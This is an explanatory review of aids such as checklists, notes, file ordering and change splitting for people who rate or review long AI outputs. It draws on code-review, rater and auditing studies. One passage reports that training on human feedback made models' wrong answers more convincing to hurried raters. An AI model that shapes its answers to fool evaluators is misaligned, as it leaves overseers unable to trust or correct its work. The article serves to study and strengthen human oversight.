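# Cognitive aids for people who review long and complex AI outputs

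## What do raters of long AI outputs do, and what counts as an aid?

A cognitive aid, such as a shopping list, is anything outside a person's head that does part of the remembering, searching or ordering that a task requires. People who review AI outputs use checklists, scoring sheets, notes, summaries, highlighted text and written critiques as aids, because they often review work that is too long to keep in mind, such as a forty-page proof, a code change across dozens of files, or a consulting report with a supporting spreadsheet. A person who judges such an output is a rater, though their job title may be annotator, grader, evaluator or reviewer.

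### Who rates, and what the ratings are for

AI companies buy ratings in bulk to train their models. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare or score a model's answers. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those ratings, and the developer adjusts the first model so that its answers get higher predicted ratings. If raters regularly overlook some kind of error, training does little to remove it, and may even favour answers in which it is hard to spot.

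OpenAI has hundreds of contractors rating ChatGPT replies on one project, Cox reported from leaked documents in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (2026). A contractor reads a real user's prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, then rates and critiques a set of replies. Anthropic confirmed that it uses human review too. *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports that some projects for OpenAI have more than ten thousand contractors, some of whom check the others' ratings. These checkers are not allowed to use any AI, including Grammarly and machine translation. Unless the employer builds an AI aid into the job, they can use only aids without AI, such as checklists and notes.

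Researchers also use ratings to measure models. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of professional work in 44 occupations, experts received a request with its reference files and ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of finished work, some by people and some by models. Other raters produce reference labels, the judgements that researchers treat as correct when they measure someone else's accuracy. In *OSReward* (2026), which concerns AI agents that operate computers, six graduate students produced these labels. They replayed the agents' runs step by step, chose a verdict for each and wrote out their reasons. Three of them labelled every run independently, and disagreements went to a more experienced researcher. The labelling and rechecking took about 800 hours.

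Reviewers also decide whether to accept work, as when an engineer decides whether to merge an agent's code or a lawyer decides whether to send a drafted memo. Often nobody records a score, and the reviewer only wants to know whether the work is good enough and, if not, what to fix. A single mistake in an accepted contract can be expensive, whereas random mistakes partly cancel out across thousands of training ratings, and the errors that raters share do the lasting damage there.

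### The steps of a review

Suppose a model has written a thirty-page report on whether a city should replace its diesel buses with electric ones. The fleet is given as 240 buses on page 4, but the costs in a table on page 17 are for 204. Neither page looks wrong by itself, so this is a delocalised defect, which a rater can see only by comparing parts of the report that are far apart.

The rater first finds out what the report was meant to do, then reads it, holding claims in mind, comparing them with later ones and looking some of them up. The rater then weighs the faults and gives a verdict. In practice these steps overlap. Gullstrand Heander, Söderberg and Rydenfält (2025), in *Code Review as Decision-Making*, listened to ten software developers think aloud through 34 code reviews. The developers first established the context of a change and the reason for it, and seldom returned to those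 questions. They then repeatedly worked to understand the code, assessed it and decided what to do next, often revisiting the same lines, until they were ready to vote. About a third of the reviews resumed after an interruption started again from the beginning.

Length changes how people read. In *Code Review Comprehension* (2025), Wurzel Gonçalves, Rani and colleagues observed ten experienced reviewers, who mostly read small code changes from beginning to end. They split larger changes into pieces, started with the easy files to get them out of the way, or started with the core of the change and followed its effects outward. One reviewer, asked why they had covered only part of a change, said "it is impossible to fit [it] into my head". A reviewer who works in pieces loses the overview, and in two of the sessions the reviewer made up for this by reading the whole change at the end.

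Those reviewers also compared the code with a solution they had expected to see. Similarly, a rater of the bus report can guess the rough cost before looking at the table. But unlike many raters, the engineers often knew the surrounding system, could ask the author questions and could count on another round of review.

Looking things up means consulting sources outside the output. *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025) lists cross-checking against other sources, consulting experts and following up cited references, along with being willing to consider other interpretations and revisit a conclusion. Raters seldom have time for all of this. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), raters judge AI-written legal work. Some tasks come with documents of more than a hundred pages, which the guide allows raters to skim or search instead of reading in full.

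Raters need a standard for weighing the flaws they find. *Remote Labor Index* (2025), a test of AI agents on remote-work projects, instructed evaluators in its training materials to forgive minor flaws in an AI deliverable if the human deliverable had the same ones. The verdict may be a preference between two outputs, a set of scores, or a vote. In the code-review system that Gullstrand Heander and colleagues studied, votes ran from −2, which blocks a change, to +2, which approves it.

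### Working memory and cognitive load

Working memory is the small store in which a person holds and combines information while doing a task. *Expanded taxonomies of human memory* reports that its contents last about 15 to 20 seconds unless the person keeps rehearsing them. Psychologists measure its size in chunks, and a chunk is whatever the person treats as one unit. The widely shared estimate is about four chunks, though *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* (Morra, Patella and Muscella, 2024) cites researchers who put it nearer seven.

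Either number is much smaller than the number of claims in a long report. If the bus report makes 40 factual claims, there are 40 × 39 / 2 = 780 pairs of claims that could contradict each other. Most pairs are unrelated, but the rater can't always tell in advance which claims are related. By page 17, the figure of 240 buses has left working memory, and the rater can recall it only if it reached long-term memory.

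People can take in much more at once when they know the subject. Sweller, van Merrienboer and Paas (2019), in *Cognitive Architecture and Instructional Design*, give the example of a printed word, which a fluent reader takes in as one element but a beginner must assemble from many squiggles. Likewise, a transport economist sees a standard cost model where a newcomer sees nine separate figures. The same output can therefore overload one rater but not another.

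Cognitive load is how much of working memory a task uses. Sweller and colleagues distinguish intrinsic, extraneous and germane load:

- Intrinsic load comes from the matter itself, from the number of elements that a person must consider together given what he or she already knows. Checking whether the savings on page 26 follow from the fleet size, the fuel price and the mileage has a high intrinsic load.
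- Extraneous load comes from the way the material is laid out and from the procedure. Flipping between a PDF and a spreadsheet to find those three numbers adds load without making the question any harder.
- Germane load is the working memory that goes into dealing with the intrinsic part. In 1998 the same authors had counted it as a separate amount that filled whatever space a cut in extraneous load set free. Total load would then never have fallen, and experiments showed that it did. They now treat germane load as a matter of where the effort goes.

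The theory is about students learning, so it applies to raters partly by analogy, but it does provide a useful warning. Better layout can lower extraneous load without losing anything, but intrinsic load falls only if the person becomes more expert or the task changes. A rater who scores the bus report section by section has less to consider at a time partly because the task no longer includes comparing page 4 with page 17.

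Cognitive offloading is psychologists' term for moving mental work onto paper or a screen. *Offloading items from memory* gives grocery lists, online calendars and calculators as everyday cases. Offloading frees working memory for other things, but *Consequences of cognitive offloading* explains that people rely more on their own memory when writing something down takes more time or effort. *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading* points out that the small effort each reminder takes adds up. Raters may well not use a note panel that needs five clicks per note.

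### The aids and the work they take over

Each aid in the table makes some steps of the review easier but adds other work. A rubric (second row) is a list of criteria that the rater uses to score the output, and it is often written for a single task.

| Aid | Work it takes over | Work it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist: a list of things to look for | Remembering what to check, and in what order | Going through items that do not apply |
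| Part-by-part scoring, by section or by the criteria of a rubric | Holding the whole output in mind; some of the weighing | Combining the scores; a separate search for faults that lie between parts |
| Notes: the rater's own record of claims and doubts | Holding claims; finding one's place after a break | Writing and rereading |
| Summary, by a person or a model | Getting oriented; holding the main line of argument | Checking the summary against the full text |
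| Highlighting and annotation tools | Searching; comparing distant passages | Learning the tool; judging marks that may be wrong |
| Critique: a written statement of what is wrong | Searching for errors; some of the weighing | Checking every alleged error |

Real tools often combine several of these. *FALTE* (Goyal, Li and Durrett, 2022) is one such tool, built for machine-written texts of about 30 to 40 sentences or more. The rater sees the text paragraph by paragraph, marks faulty passages and gives each an error type. Earlier paragraphs and marks stay on the screen, so the rater need not remember them. Pointing at a name highlights its other appearances, so the rater need not search for them. To record a repetition or a contradiction, the kind of fault found in the fleet numbers, the rater marks two passages.

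A training course is not an aid in this sense, because it changes the rater's own knowledge or skills. Longer deadlines and better pay are not aids either. Critiques are a borderline case because, unlike a checklist, which leaves every judgement to the rater, a critique contains a judgement that the rater may accept without checking. Over-reliance means following an assistant when it is wrong, and so doing worse than without it.

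### Measuring whether an aid helps

Suppose the bus report contains 8 errors, and a rater reports 9, of which 5 are real. The detection rate, or recall, is the share of the actual errors that the rater finds, here 5/8 or 62.5%. The other 4 reported errors are false alarms, so precision, the share of reported errors that are real, is 5/9 or about 56%. Experimenters often plant errors in a text, called seeded errors, because they need to know how many errors it contains to calculate the detection rate.

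Neither figure is enough without the other. If the same rater uses an aid and makes 14 reports, 6 of which identify real errors, detection rises to 75% but the share of correct reports falls to 43%. If the report's owner needs ten minutes to check each alleged error, checking now takes 140 minutes instead of 90, so catching one more error takes an extra 50 minutes. That time is well spent if the error is the fleet size, but not if it is a misspelt street name. When raters only choose between two outputs, there are no errors to count, so researchers measure accuracy as the share of choices that match the reference label.

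The time required includes the rater's own minutes as well as the checking afterwards. Expert annotators in *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026) averaged 68 minutes per case when they compared AI-written evaluation plans and code. *JudgmentBench* set a limit of about 20 minutes per evaluation. *Remote Labor Index* set limits of 20 or 30 minutes, depending on the kind of evaluation, and predicts that reviews will take longer as glaring errors disappear. Under a fixed limit, time spent on an aid leaves less time for reading.

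For the acceptance of work, Patwardhan and colleagues offer a simple calculation. A professional tries the model once, reviews the result, and does the job by hand if the result is not good enough. The expected time is

M + R + (1 − w) × H

where M is the model's working time, R the review time, H the time to do the job by hand, and w the chance that the model's work is good enough. They estimate w by how often graders preferred the model's work to a human expert's. R averaged 109 minutes in their data and H 404. With M close to zero, the model saves time only if w exceeds 109/404, or 27%. An aid that cut review to 80 minutes would lower that threshold to 20%, and one that stretched it to 140 would raise it to 35%. The formula takes the reviewer's verdict as correct, however, so a bad piece of work that slips through costs nothing in it. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves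 out the cost of catastrophic mistakes.

Researchers also report inter-rater agreement, which is how often raters give the same judgement, corrected for chance. A common form of the correction is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

so that 1 means full agreement and 0 means no more than luck would give. If two raters choose between two equally common verdicts and agree 71% of the time, chance alone would have given 50%, and κ is 0.21/0.50 = 0.42.

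Raters can agree with each other and still be wrong. Suppose two raters review ten reports, five of which contain a serious arithmetic error. Both raters reject the five reports that lack a list of sources and pass the other five, which happen to be the ones with the errors. The raters agree on all ten reports, so κ is 1, but every verdict is wrong. Reference labels can be wrong for the same reason. The *OSReward* procedure sends a case to a senior researcher when its three annotators disagree, so a mistake that all three share does not trigger that review.

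## Where do reviewers miss errors in long outputs, and does rearranging the material help?

Some errors get through because nobody looks for them. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 AI-written pull requests, which are proposed code changes that wait for someone to accept them, on the code-sharing site GitHub. About 61% had no review on record and another 23% had reviews only from AI agents, so a person took part in reviewing about 16%. The true share may be higher, since a developer who reads an agent's work before accepting it may leave no comment.

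People seem to review AI-written code about as often as human-written code. In repositories that received changes from both agents and people, a person reviewed about 30% of the AI-written pull requests and 31% of the human-written ones. Humans reviewed 6% of the AI-written changes without an AI reviewer, compared with 17% of the human-written ones. About a quarter of the human comments on AI-written changes were instructions to an agent, such as a request to fix a failing test, compared with under 2% on human-written changes. Counting human comments therefore overstates how much people evaluate the code. The remaining comments also include short approvals such as "lgtm" (looks good to me).

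### Silent defects and misplaced confidence

When people do review, they often stop after checks that could not have exposed the error. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 Python programmers, mostly of intermediate skill, each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent wrote correct code. In two others, its code failed the automatic checks, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the remaining two, its code contained a silent defect, a planted error that the automatic checks did not catch. Participants had to pass the checks before moving on, but they were warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs and question the agent.

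Participants readily noticed the visible failures but fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Mean confidence in the first round was 4.30 for the defects they fixed and 4.12 for those they did not, so confidence barely indicated whether they had fixed a defect. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

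In one task the agent had to add up a member's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again would not necessarily show this, and nor would a test with a cancelled charge. A test with one charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. Dissanayake and colleagues traced what participants did in every silent-defect task, and the 43 failures ended at these points:

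| Where the review ended | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The participant ran only the compulsory checks | 6 |
| The participant checked in a general way, for example by running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its code | 23 |
| The participant tested a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| The participant produced output that exposed the defect, but did not recognise it | 5 |
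| The participant recognised the defect, but did not fix it | 4 |

So in two thirds of the failures, the participant tested nothing specific to the task. A general reminder to check the code would probably have done little, because participants already went beyond the compulsory checks in 65 of the 71 tasks. They needed help deciding what to test, so a checklist would have to name the risk, such as refunds, to help here.

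After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done. They then fixed 51% of the silent defects in the second round, up from 28% in the first. They made extra checks about as often as before, but aimed them better and understood the results better. Some of this improvement may be due to practice. Their mean confidence hardly changed, going from 4.17 to 4.09.

Time spent and self-rated thoroughness were more informative than confidence. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the silent-defect tasks they got right and 5.8 on those they got wrong, although part of that gap must be the time it takes to repair a defect once found. They also rated, on a five-point scale, how thoroughly they had checked the agent's work. The sixteen participants who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed. Asking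 raters how much they checked may be more useful than asking how sure they are, provided that each rater's answer is compared only with the same person's other answers.

Seeing a check fail seemed to make participants more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with a failed check, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. This evidence is weak because only six people faced the second situation. If the effect holds up, a reviewer who has just accepted several good outputs is less likely to catch the next bad one.

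Each task asked for a single function, so length can't explain these misses. The researchers chose the defects, and the success rate ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so the 39% figure doesn't estimate how many defects reviewers catch in ordinary work.

Training on human feedback can make errors harder for reviewers to catch. Wen and colleagues reported in 2024 that it made wrong answers more convincing to raters who worked under a time limit. We would expect this if hurried raters score a plausible wrong answer as highly as a right one, since training then rewards both. The models of 2024 are now old, so the size of the effect then is a poor guide to its size today. But the incentive remains wherever developers train on quick human ratings, and errors that survive such training may be harder to spot than the ones experimenters plant by hand.

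### Defects that lie between distant parts

Longer outputs introduce errors like the mismatched fleet numbers in the bus report. Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli (2019), in *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, tested whether people with more working memory find more of these delocalised defects. Fifty developers, nearly all of them professionals, reviewed one small change to the code of a text editor and then two larger ones. They saw 31 lines in two files for the small change, and 233 and 490 lines in seven files each for the larger ones. The changes contained 22 defects, most of them planted for the study, and six of the 22 were delocalised. Afterwards, 45 of the developers took a memory test in which they remembered letters while doing arithmetic.

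Developers with higher memory scores tended to find more delocalised defects. The correlation (Kendall's τ, which measures how far two rankings agree and runs from −1 to 1) was 0.24 for these defects and −0.01 for all others. Even for delocalised defects, the time a developer spent on the reviews mattered more than the memory score, and some high scorers found few. Baum and colleagues reported correlations and did not test an aid, but their results suggest that a tool that keeps the first half of a comparison in view would help mainly with delocalised defects and do little for an error in a single line.

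A delocalised defect can be easier to find than a local one. In the small change, 76% of the developers found the delocalised defect, while on average 50% found each of the two local ones. The two halves of the delocalised defect were in neighbouring parts of a very short change. In one of the larger changes, the developers found 21% of the delocalised defects and 41% of the others, and in the other larger change they found 35% of both kinds. The comparison is rough because the defects also differed in other ways, but it fits the idea that delocalised defects are hard to find because of the distance between their two halves.

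The size of the change mattered for both kinds. The developers found 59% of the defects in the small change and 35% in the larger ones. For a fairer comparison, Baum and colleagues looked at one type of defect that appeared in both the small and larger changes, a call that passes two values in the wrong order. In the small change, 38 of 50 developers found it, while in a larger change that came straight afterwards, 9 of 25 found one such defect.

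Developers with low working-memory scores did not lose the most on the larger changes, as they should have if those changes had overloaded their memory. The developers may have put less effort into each line. They were also getting tired or bored, since they spent an average of 30 minutes on the first large change and 21 on the second. The cause affects which remedy will help, because notes can relieve an overloaded memory but won't make a bored reviewer keep reading.

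Records of real reviews show a similar pattern. Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021), in *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, compared 516 reviews that caught a security defect in Chromium OS, an open-source operating system, with 374 that missed one. Reviewers were more likely to catch defects they could understand from a few lines, such as a wrongly calculated buffer size, than defects that required a wider view of the code, for example of how long a program keeps using a resource. They were also less likely to catch a defect when a change touched more directories. Such changes may be harder to review for other reasons too, but unlike the experiments, this study examined real defects in ordinary work.

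### Errors near the end

Review tools usually list files alphabetically. According to Bacchelli (2022), reviewers in an earlier study started with the first file in more than half of the reviews, and almost 40% of their moves were to the next file in the list.

Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022), in *First Come First Served*, tested whether a file's position affects what reviewers find. They asked 106 people, most of them software developers, to review a change of five files, each about 50 lines long. One defect was in the first file and an unrelated one was in the last. For about half of the participants, the researchers swapped these two files, which they had designed to be independent of each other. They did not tell participants about the defects.

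One of the defects was a condition that failed to cover a borderline case. The position of its file clearly mattered, since 34 of 56 participants (61%) found the defect when the file came first and 18 of 50 (36%) found it when the file came last. The other defect was a missing command that let the program run on into the wrong branch. It was found by 26 of 50 participants (52%) when its file came first and 24 of 56 (43%) when its file came last, a difference that could easily be chance.

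Fregnan and colleagues report the clear result as 64% lower odds of finding the defect. Odds are the ratio of successes to failures, here 34 to 22 compared with 18 to 32. The chance of finding the defect fell by about two fifths, from 61% to 36%, but later papers sometimes quote the 64% as the fall in chance.

Participants had the first file on their screens for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1. Yet about three quarters of them said afterwards that a file's position had not influenced whether they found the defects. Reviewers who don't notice their attention fading will not correct for it by themselves.

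In the same paper's analysis of 219,476 pull requests, later files received fewer comments, even after adjusting for the number of changed lines and whether a file contained tests. But a file can receive few comments because it has few faults, so *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) looked at later bug fixes. It covered 330,343 pull requests from 182 projects, and counted a file as having a missed bug if the next pull request that touched it included a bug fix to that file, identified by words such as "fix" or "error" in the programmers' descriptions. The share of files counted as having a missed bug rose from 56.7% in first position to 61.5% in thirtieth.

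This is a small difference on a very rough measure, by which more than half of the files in the data had a missed bug. The comparison also mixes position with size, because only a very large pull request has a thirtieth file. The experiment by Fregnan and colleagues is much better evidence that position matters, though it rests on two defects in about 250 lines of code. A rater who reads a long report from beginning to end probably also tires towards the end. But the parts of a report form an argument, unlike five loosely connected files, and the rater may read the last pages more carefully because they contain the conclusions.

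### Changing the order

*Breaking the Alphabet* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026), a separate study by the same team, surveyed 1,355 developers about file order. Only 10% of those who gave an opinion called alphabetical order optimal, although 42% said they follow it. The researchers estimate that about two thirds want to customise the order. When asked whether file order had ever affected their ability to find bugs, about 8% said yes and more than half said maybe. These answers are opinions, and participants in the file-position experiment were mostly wrong about the same question.

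No order removes the position effect, because some file always comes last. Fregnan and colleagues suggest that tools could show the most problematic files first. That would help if someone knew in advance which files those were, but a wrong guess would push them further down. When several raters judge the same output, each could start in a different place so that the same pages don't always come last. This should make it less likely that all of them miss the same error, though it would not make any single rater better.

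Reordering can also bring related parts together, so that the reviewer has less to remember between them. Baum and colleagues tested this in the same experiment. Their good orders kept related pieces of code together and gave information before the reader needed it, while their bad orders did the opposite. Each developer reviewed the two larger changes, each in a different kind of order.

Eighteen developers reviewed code in a good and a bad order, both of which kept each file in one piece, and found a median of 8.7 defects per hour with the good order and 5.5 with the bad one. With so few people and so much variation between them, chance could explain the difference (p = 0.11). Another 18 developers used orders that could mix pieces of different files. Their median was higher with the good order, 9.4 against 7.0, but their mean was slightly lower, 9.4 against 9.8. Baum and colleagues had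 calculated that they needed at least 60 participants, and concluded that they could not tell whether order matters.

The case for reordering the material is still mostly theoretical. Many reviewers say they want it, and it takes little effort when a tool can do it automatically, but it can't be relied on to raise the detection rate. In a written report, the argument also depends on the order. A tool could more safely leave the text as it is and show a related passage from elsewhere beside the one the reviewer is reading.

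### Splitting a change

Programmers often mix unrelated work in one pull request, such as a new feature and a cleanup of old code. This is called a tangled change, and the obvious remedy is to submit each piece separately. An earlier study found that students did better on review tasks when the changes were separated, and took about the same time.

In *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (2019), 28 professional developers and graduate students reviewed about 100 changed lines in seven files of a simple arcade game. The change gave one enemy new behaviour and moved some code that all the enemies shared. Half of the participants received both parts in one pull request, and the other half received each part in a separate pull request. All of them had first practised by adding features to the game. The researchers had seeded three defects.

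| | One tangled change | Two separate changes |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 14 | 14 |
| Defects found, out of 42 possible | 20 | 17 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 |
| Mean review time | 14.2 minutes | 13.4 minutes |

Splitting the tangled change into separate changes did not help reviewers find more defects; they found slightly fewer, but the difference was well within chance (p = 0.6). Reviewers of the separate changes raised fewer false alarms (p = 0.03), so the share of reported defects that were real rose from 77% to 94%. In one false alarm, a reviewer of the tangled change objected that only one class used a certain method, when related classes used it too. Reviewers of the separate changes also suggested more improvements, but that difference was not statistically significant.

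The result for false alarms rests on seven comments. It is also the only clear difference among several outcomes that the researchers tested without correcting for the number of tests, so it could be due to chance. If the effect is real, it is useful, because someone has to check every false alarm and the reviewers took no longer with the split.

The experiment does not settle whether splitting would help with a really large change, since a hundred lines is not much. The results of Baum and colleagues give some reason to expect that reviewers would find more errors in smaller pieces. But their study compared small and large changes from different pieces of code rather than splitting one large change, and the small one always came first.

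Where the material is split also matters. The two halves of the arcade-game change had different purposes, so a reviewer lost little by seeing them separately. If someone splits the bus report after page 10 and gives the halves to two raters, neither can see that the number of buses has changed. A developer who asks an agent for smaller pull requests should therefore ask for one purpose in each, and someone still has to check that the pieces fit together.

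## Do checklists help reviewers find more errors?

Many of the programmers studied by Dissanayake and colleagues failed to test for specific risks, which can be put on a checklist. Software companies have used checklists to inspect code since the 1970s, and audit firms use them to look for signs of fraud. In experiments on code, checklists have made little measurable difference to how many defects people find. In two auditing experiments, people with a checklist judged a fraudulent company to be less risky than people without one did.

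### A plain list and a guided list

Wurzel Gonçalves, Fregnan and colleagues (2022), in *Do explicit review strategies improve code review performance?*, tested two kinds of checklist on Java developers at an outsourcing company in India. They hired 70 developers and analysed the results of 67. The developers reviewed the three changes to a text editor that Baum and colleagues had used in their experiment on working memory, a small one with 3 defects and two larger ones with 9 and 10. The researchers assigned them at random to one of these conditions:

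- No aid (29 developers).
- A checklist of 18 items next to the code (23 developers). The items came from published Microsoft checklists. Some concerned the change as a whole, and others concerned each class or each method, which are the larger and smaller units of a Java program. Developers could take the items in any order, and a warning appeared if they tried to finish with some unmarked.
- A guided checklist with the same items (15 developers). The tool led them through the change one class and one method at a time, highlighted the code in question and showed only the items that applied to it. They had to mark each item before they could go on.

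At least one checklist item covered each defect without revealing its location. This favors the checklist, because people who write one for ordinary work don't know which errors it will need to catch.

The published percentages correspond to the counts in this table. The second number in each cell is the number of defects multiplied by the number of developers whose reviews counted.

| | No aid | Checklist | Guided checklist |
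|---|---|---|---|
| Small change, 3 defects | 6 of 81 (7.4%) | 9 of 66 (13.6%) | 9 of 45 (20.0%) |
| Large change A, 9 defects | 20 of 234 (8.5%) | 12 of 162 (7.4%) | 8 of 135 (5.9%) |
| Large change B, 10 defects | 3 of 250 (1.2%) | 8 of 200 (4.0%) | 3 of 130 (2.3%) |
| Mean time for all three | 51 minutes | 52 minutes | 82 minutes |

Developers using the guided checklist did best on the small change, those using the plain checklist did best on large change B, and those without an aid did best on large change A. When Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues compared all three groups, detection did not differ significantly on any of the changes. They then compared each aid with no aid. The guided checklist had a significant advantage on the small change (p < 0.05), and the plain checklist had a weaker one on large change B (p < 0.1). The first advantage disappeared once they accounted for stress,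 review time and hours already worked that day. The second is based on only eight defects found with the plain checklist and three without an aid. With this many comparisons, one or two such results could easily arise by chance.

Developers in every group found very few defects. They found 12.5% in the small change, 7.5% in large change A and 2.4% in large change B, far below the 59% and 35% in the experiment by Baum and colleagues. More than 70% of them did not usually review code, and 39 had already worked a full day. They also had trouble understanding the code. When asked after each review what the change did, they answered about 60% of the questions correctly for the small change but under half for the larger ones. A reminder to check that a call passes its values in the right order doesn't help a reviewer who can't tell what the right order is. The experiment is therefore a poor guide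 to how a checklist affects experienced reviewers, though it may be more useful for predicting what happens when a company gives one to people who barely understand the work.

The guided version took half an hour longer on average, but a few very slow reviewers account for much of that. The medians were 53 minutes with it and 42 without an aid. Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues suspect that the fixed route suits a short review but hinders a long one. This fits their later observation that experienced reviewers choose their own path through a large change. A tool that makes reviewers check one method at a time makes it harder to follow a value from one method into the next. But the evidence for harm on the larger changes is as weak as the evidence for benefit on the small one.

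### Does a checklist work by lowering cognitive load?

The usual argument for checklists is that reviewers who don't have to remember what to look for have more working memory free for the code. The guided version should free even more, because reviewers consider less code at a time and do less searching. On this theory, the aids should lower cognitive load, and reviewers with lower load should find more defects.

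Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues measured cognitive load after each review with a twelve-question form, scored from 1 to 7. On large change B, the average was 5.31 without an aid and 4.68 with the plain checklist, a significant difference. The guided checklist, which was expected to lower load the most, had no significant effect on it. On the small change, developers who reported higher load found more defects, the opposite of what was predicted, and large change A showed a similar but weaker pattern. The researchers had planned to calculate how much of the checklist's benefit came from lower load, but they dropped this because there was no clear benefit to explain.

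This doesn't mean that overloading reviewers would help them. Half of the questions on the form were about how demanding the task was, and half were about how much effort the person had put in, so a developer who works hard at a difficult change gets a higher score than one who gives up. In every group and on every change, the typical developer found no defects, so effort may well have set apart the few who found some. A checklist that led people to try less hard would also lower the score. Load questionnaires are therefore a poor substitute for counting the errors people find.

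The theory may still hold for delocalised defects, where working memory seems to matter most. But a checklist does little to reduce the load on working memory. Even if an item reminds someone rating the bus report to compare the fleet numbers, they still have to find page 4 again and remember the figure while turning to page 17.

### Checklists and other ways of reading

In an experiment with students, checklists did worse than the paper's conclusion suggests. Akinola and Osofisan (2009), in *An Empirical Comparative Study of Checklistbased and Ad Hoc Code Reading Techniques*, had 20 final-year computer science students in Nigeria inspect a 156-line program for matrix calculations, seeded with 18 errors. Only ten of the students had a checklist.

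| Average per student | No aid | Checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Errors found, out of 18 | 8.2 (46%) | 6.0 (33%) |
| False alarms | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| Time | 59 minutes | 42 minutes |

Akinola and Osofisan conclude that the two methods are equally good, because the difference in detection was not significant (p = 0.27). But for that test they sorted the students into imaginary teams of one to four people and compared only the four team averages for each method. A standard t-test on the 20 individual scores gives p ≈ 0.005, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

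The students with a checklist also stopped earlier. Both groups found between eight and nine errors per hour, so the checklist users searched about as efficiently but for less time. They may have felt done when they reached the end of the list, although no one asked the students why they stopped. If so, a simple remedy would be to tell reviewers to reread the work without the list.

Most other comparisons of checklists with unaided reading have found no difference. Akinola and Osofisan report that Porter, Votta and Basili found none in 1995 for software requirements, the documents that describe what a program has to do, and that Lanubile and Visaggio later got the same result. Requirements are written in ordinary language, so in that respect these experiments are closer to reviewing an AI-written report than experiments on code are.

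Porter, Votta and Basili also tested scenario-based reading, which had a higher detection rate than both checklists and unaided reading. Each reviewer follows a procedure designed for one kind of fault, instead of a general list. For the bus report, one rater might trace every number from where it first appears through each calculation that uses it, and another might look for the evidence behind each recommendation. In perspective-based reading, a related method that Basili and colleagues developed, each reviewer reads as someone who has to use the document. A rater could read the bus report as the city's finance officer and try to draw up a budget from it.

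Both methods give the reader a task to do with the text, which may expose a gap that a yes-or-no question would not. They also let several raters divide the work by following different procedures, which makes them less likely to all overlook the same thing than if they shared a checklist. A rater who works alone has to carry out several procedures in turn or leave some kinds of fault unexamined.

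Later results are less favourable to these methods. In one comparison that Akinola and Osofisan cite, reviewers of software design diagrams found 70% of the defects with a checklist and 69% with perspective-based reading, though the checklist took longer. In 2003, Dunsmore, Roper and Wood compared a checklist with two code-reading methods that were more structured, and the checklist performed best overall. Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues cite further studies on both sides, and note that reviewers seem to accept checklists more readily than scenarios. A procedure that suits the material can probably work better than a general checklist, but adding detail doesn't by itself improve a procedure.

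### Fraud checklists in auditing

Auditors who assess the risk of fraud read a great deal about a company and then give an overall rating. This is more like scoring a long report than finding separate defects in a code change. However, many people who rate AI outputs have no training comparable to an auditor's.

Asare and Wright (2004), in *The Effectiveness of Alternative Risk Assessment and Program Planning Tools*, gave 69 auditors a case based on a real fraud that had led to action by the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The auditors with a standard risk checklist rated the risk of fraud lower than those without one. Because the company had committed fraud, the lower ratings were less accurate. This result alone can't show whether the checklist made auditors less able to recognise fraud or just made them give every company lower ratings.

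Wood's *The impact of decision aid use on the dilution effect* describes an earlier experiment by Pincus (1989) that helps with this question because it included an honest company as well as a fraudulent one. Auditors who filled in a questionnaire about red flags, the warning signs of fraud, gave the fraudulent company a lower risk rating than auditors without the questionnaire. The questionnaire made no significant difference to the honest company's rating. If it had made auditors more lenient in general, both ratings should have been lower, unless the honest company's was already too low to fall much.

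A rating that is too low can affect the rest of the audit. In Asare and Wright's study, auditors who rated the risk higher were more willing to consult a fraud specialist, though they did not plan better audit procedures. In another experiment with professional auditors, *Fraud risk assessments and auditors’ professional skepticism*, those who started from a low fraud rating were less sceptical in their later work than those who started without one.

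Asare and Wright also tested a standard audit programme, a list of the steps an auditor should carry out. Auditors who received one designed less effective plans for dealing with the fraud than auditors who started from nothing, measured against a benchmark that a panel of experts had approved. The standard steps may have looked complete enough that auditors added little of their own. A test or review plan that a company reuses for every AI output could have the same effect.

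At least one experiment found no harm from checklists. *Auditors' memory for documented evidence* (Plumlee, Tuttle and Moeckel, 2002) compared auditors who recorded evidence on a prepared checklist with auditors who wrote it down in their own words. The checklist users finished faster and spent less time on the evidence, and the two groups' risk ratings did not differ. If the ratings were equally good, the checklist simply saved time.

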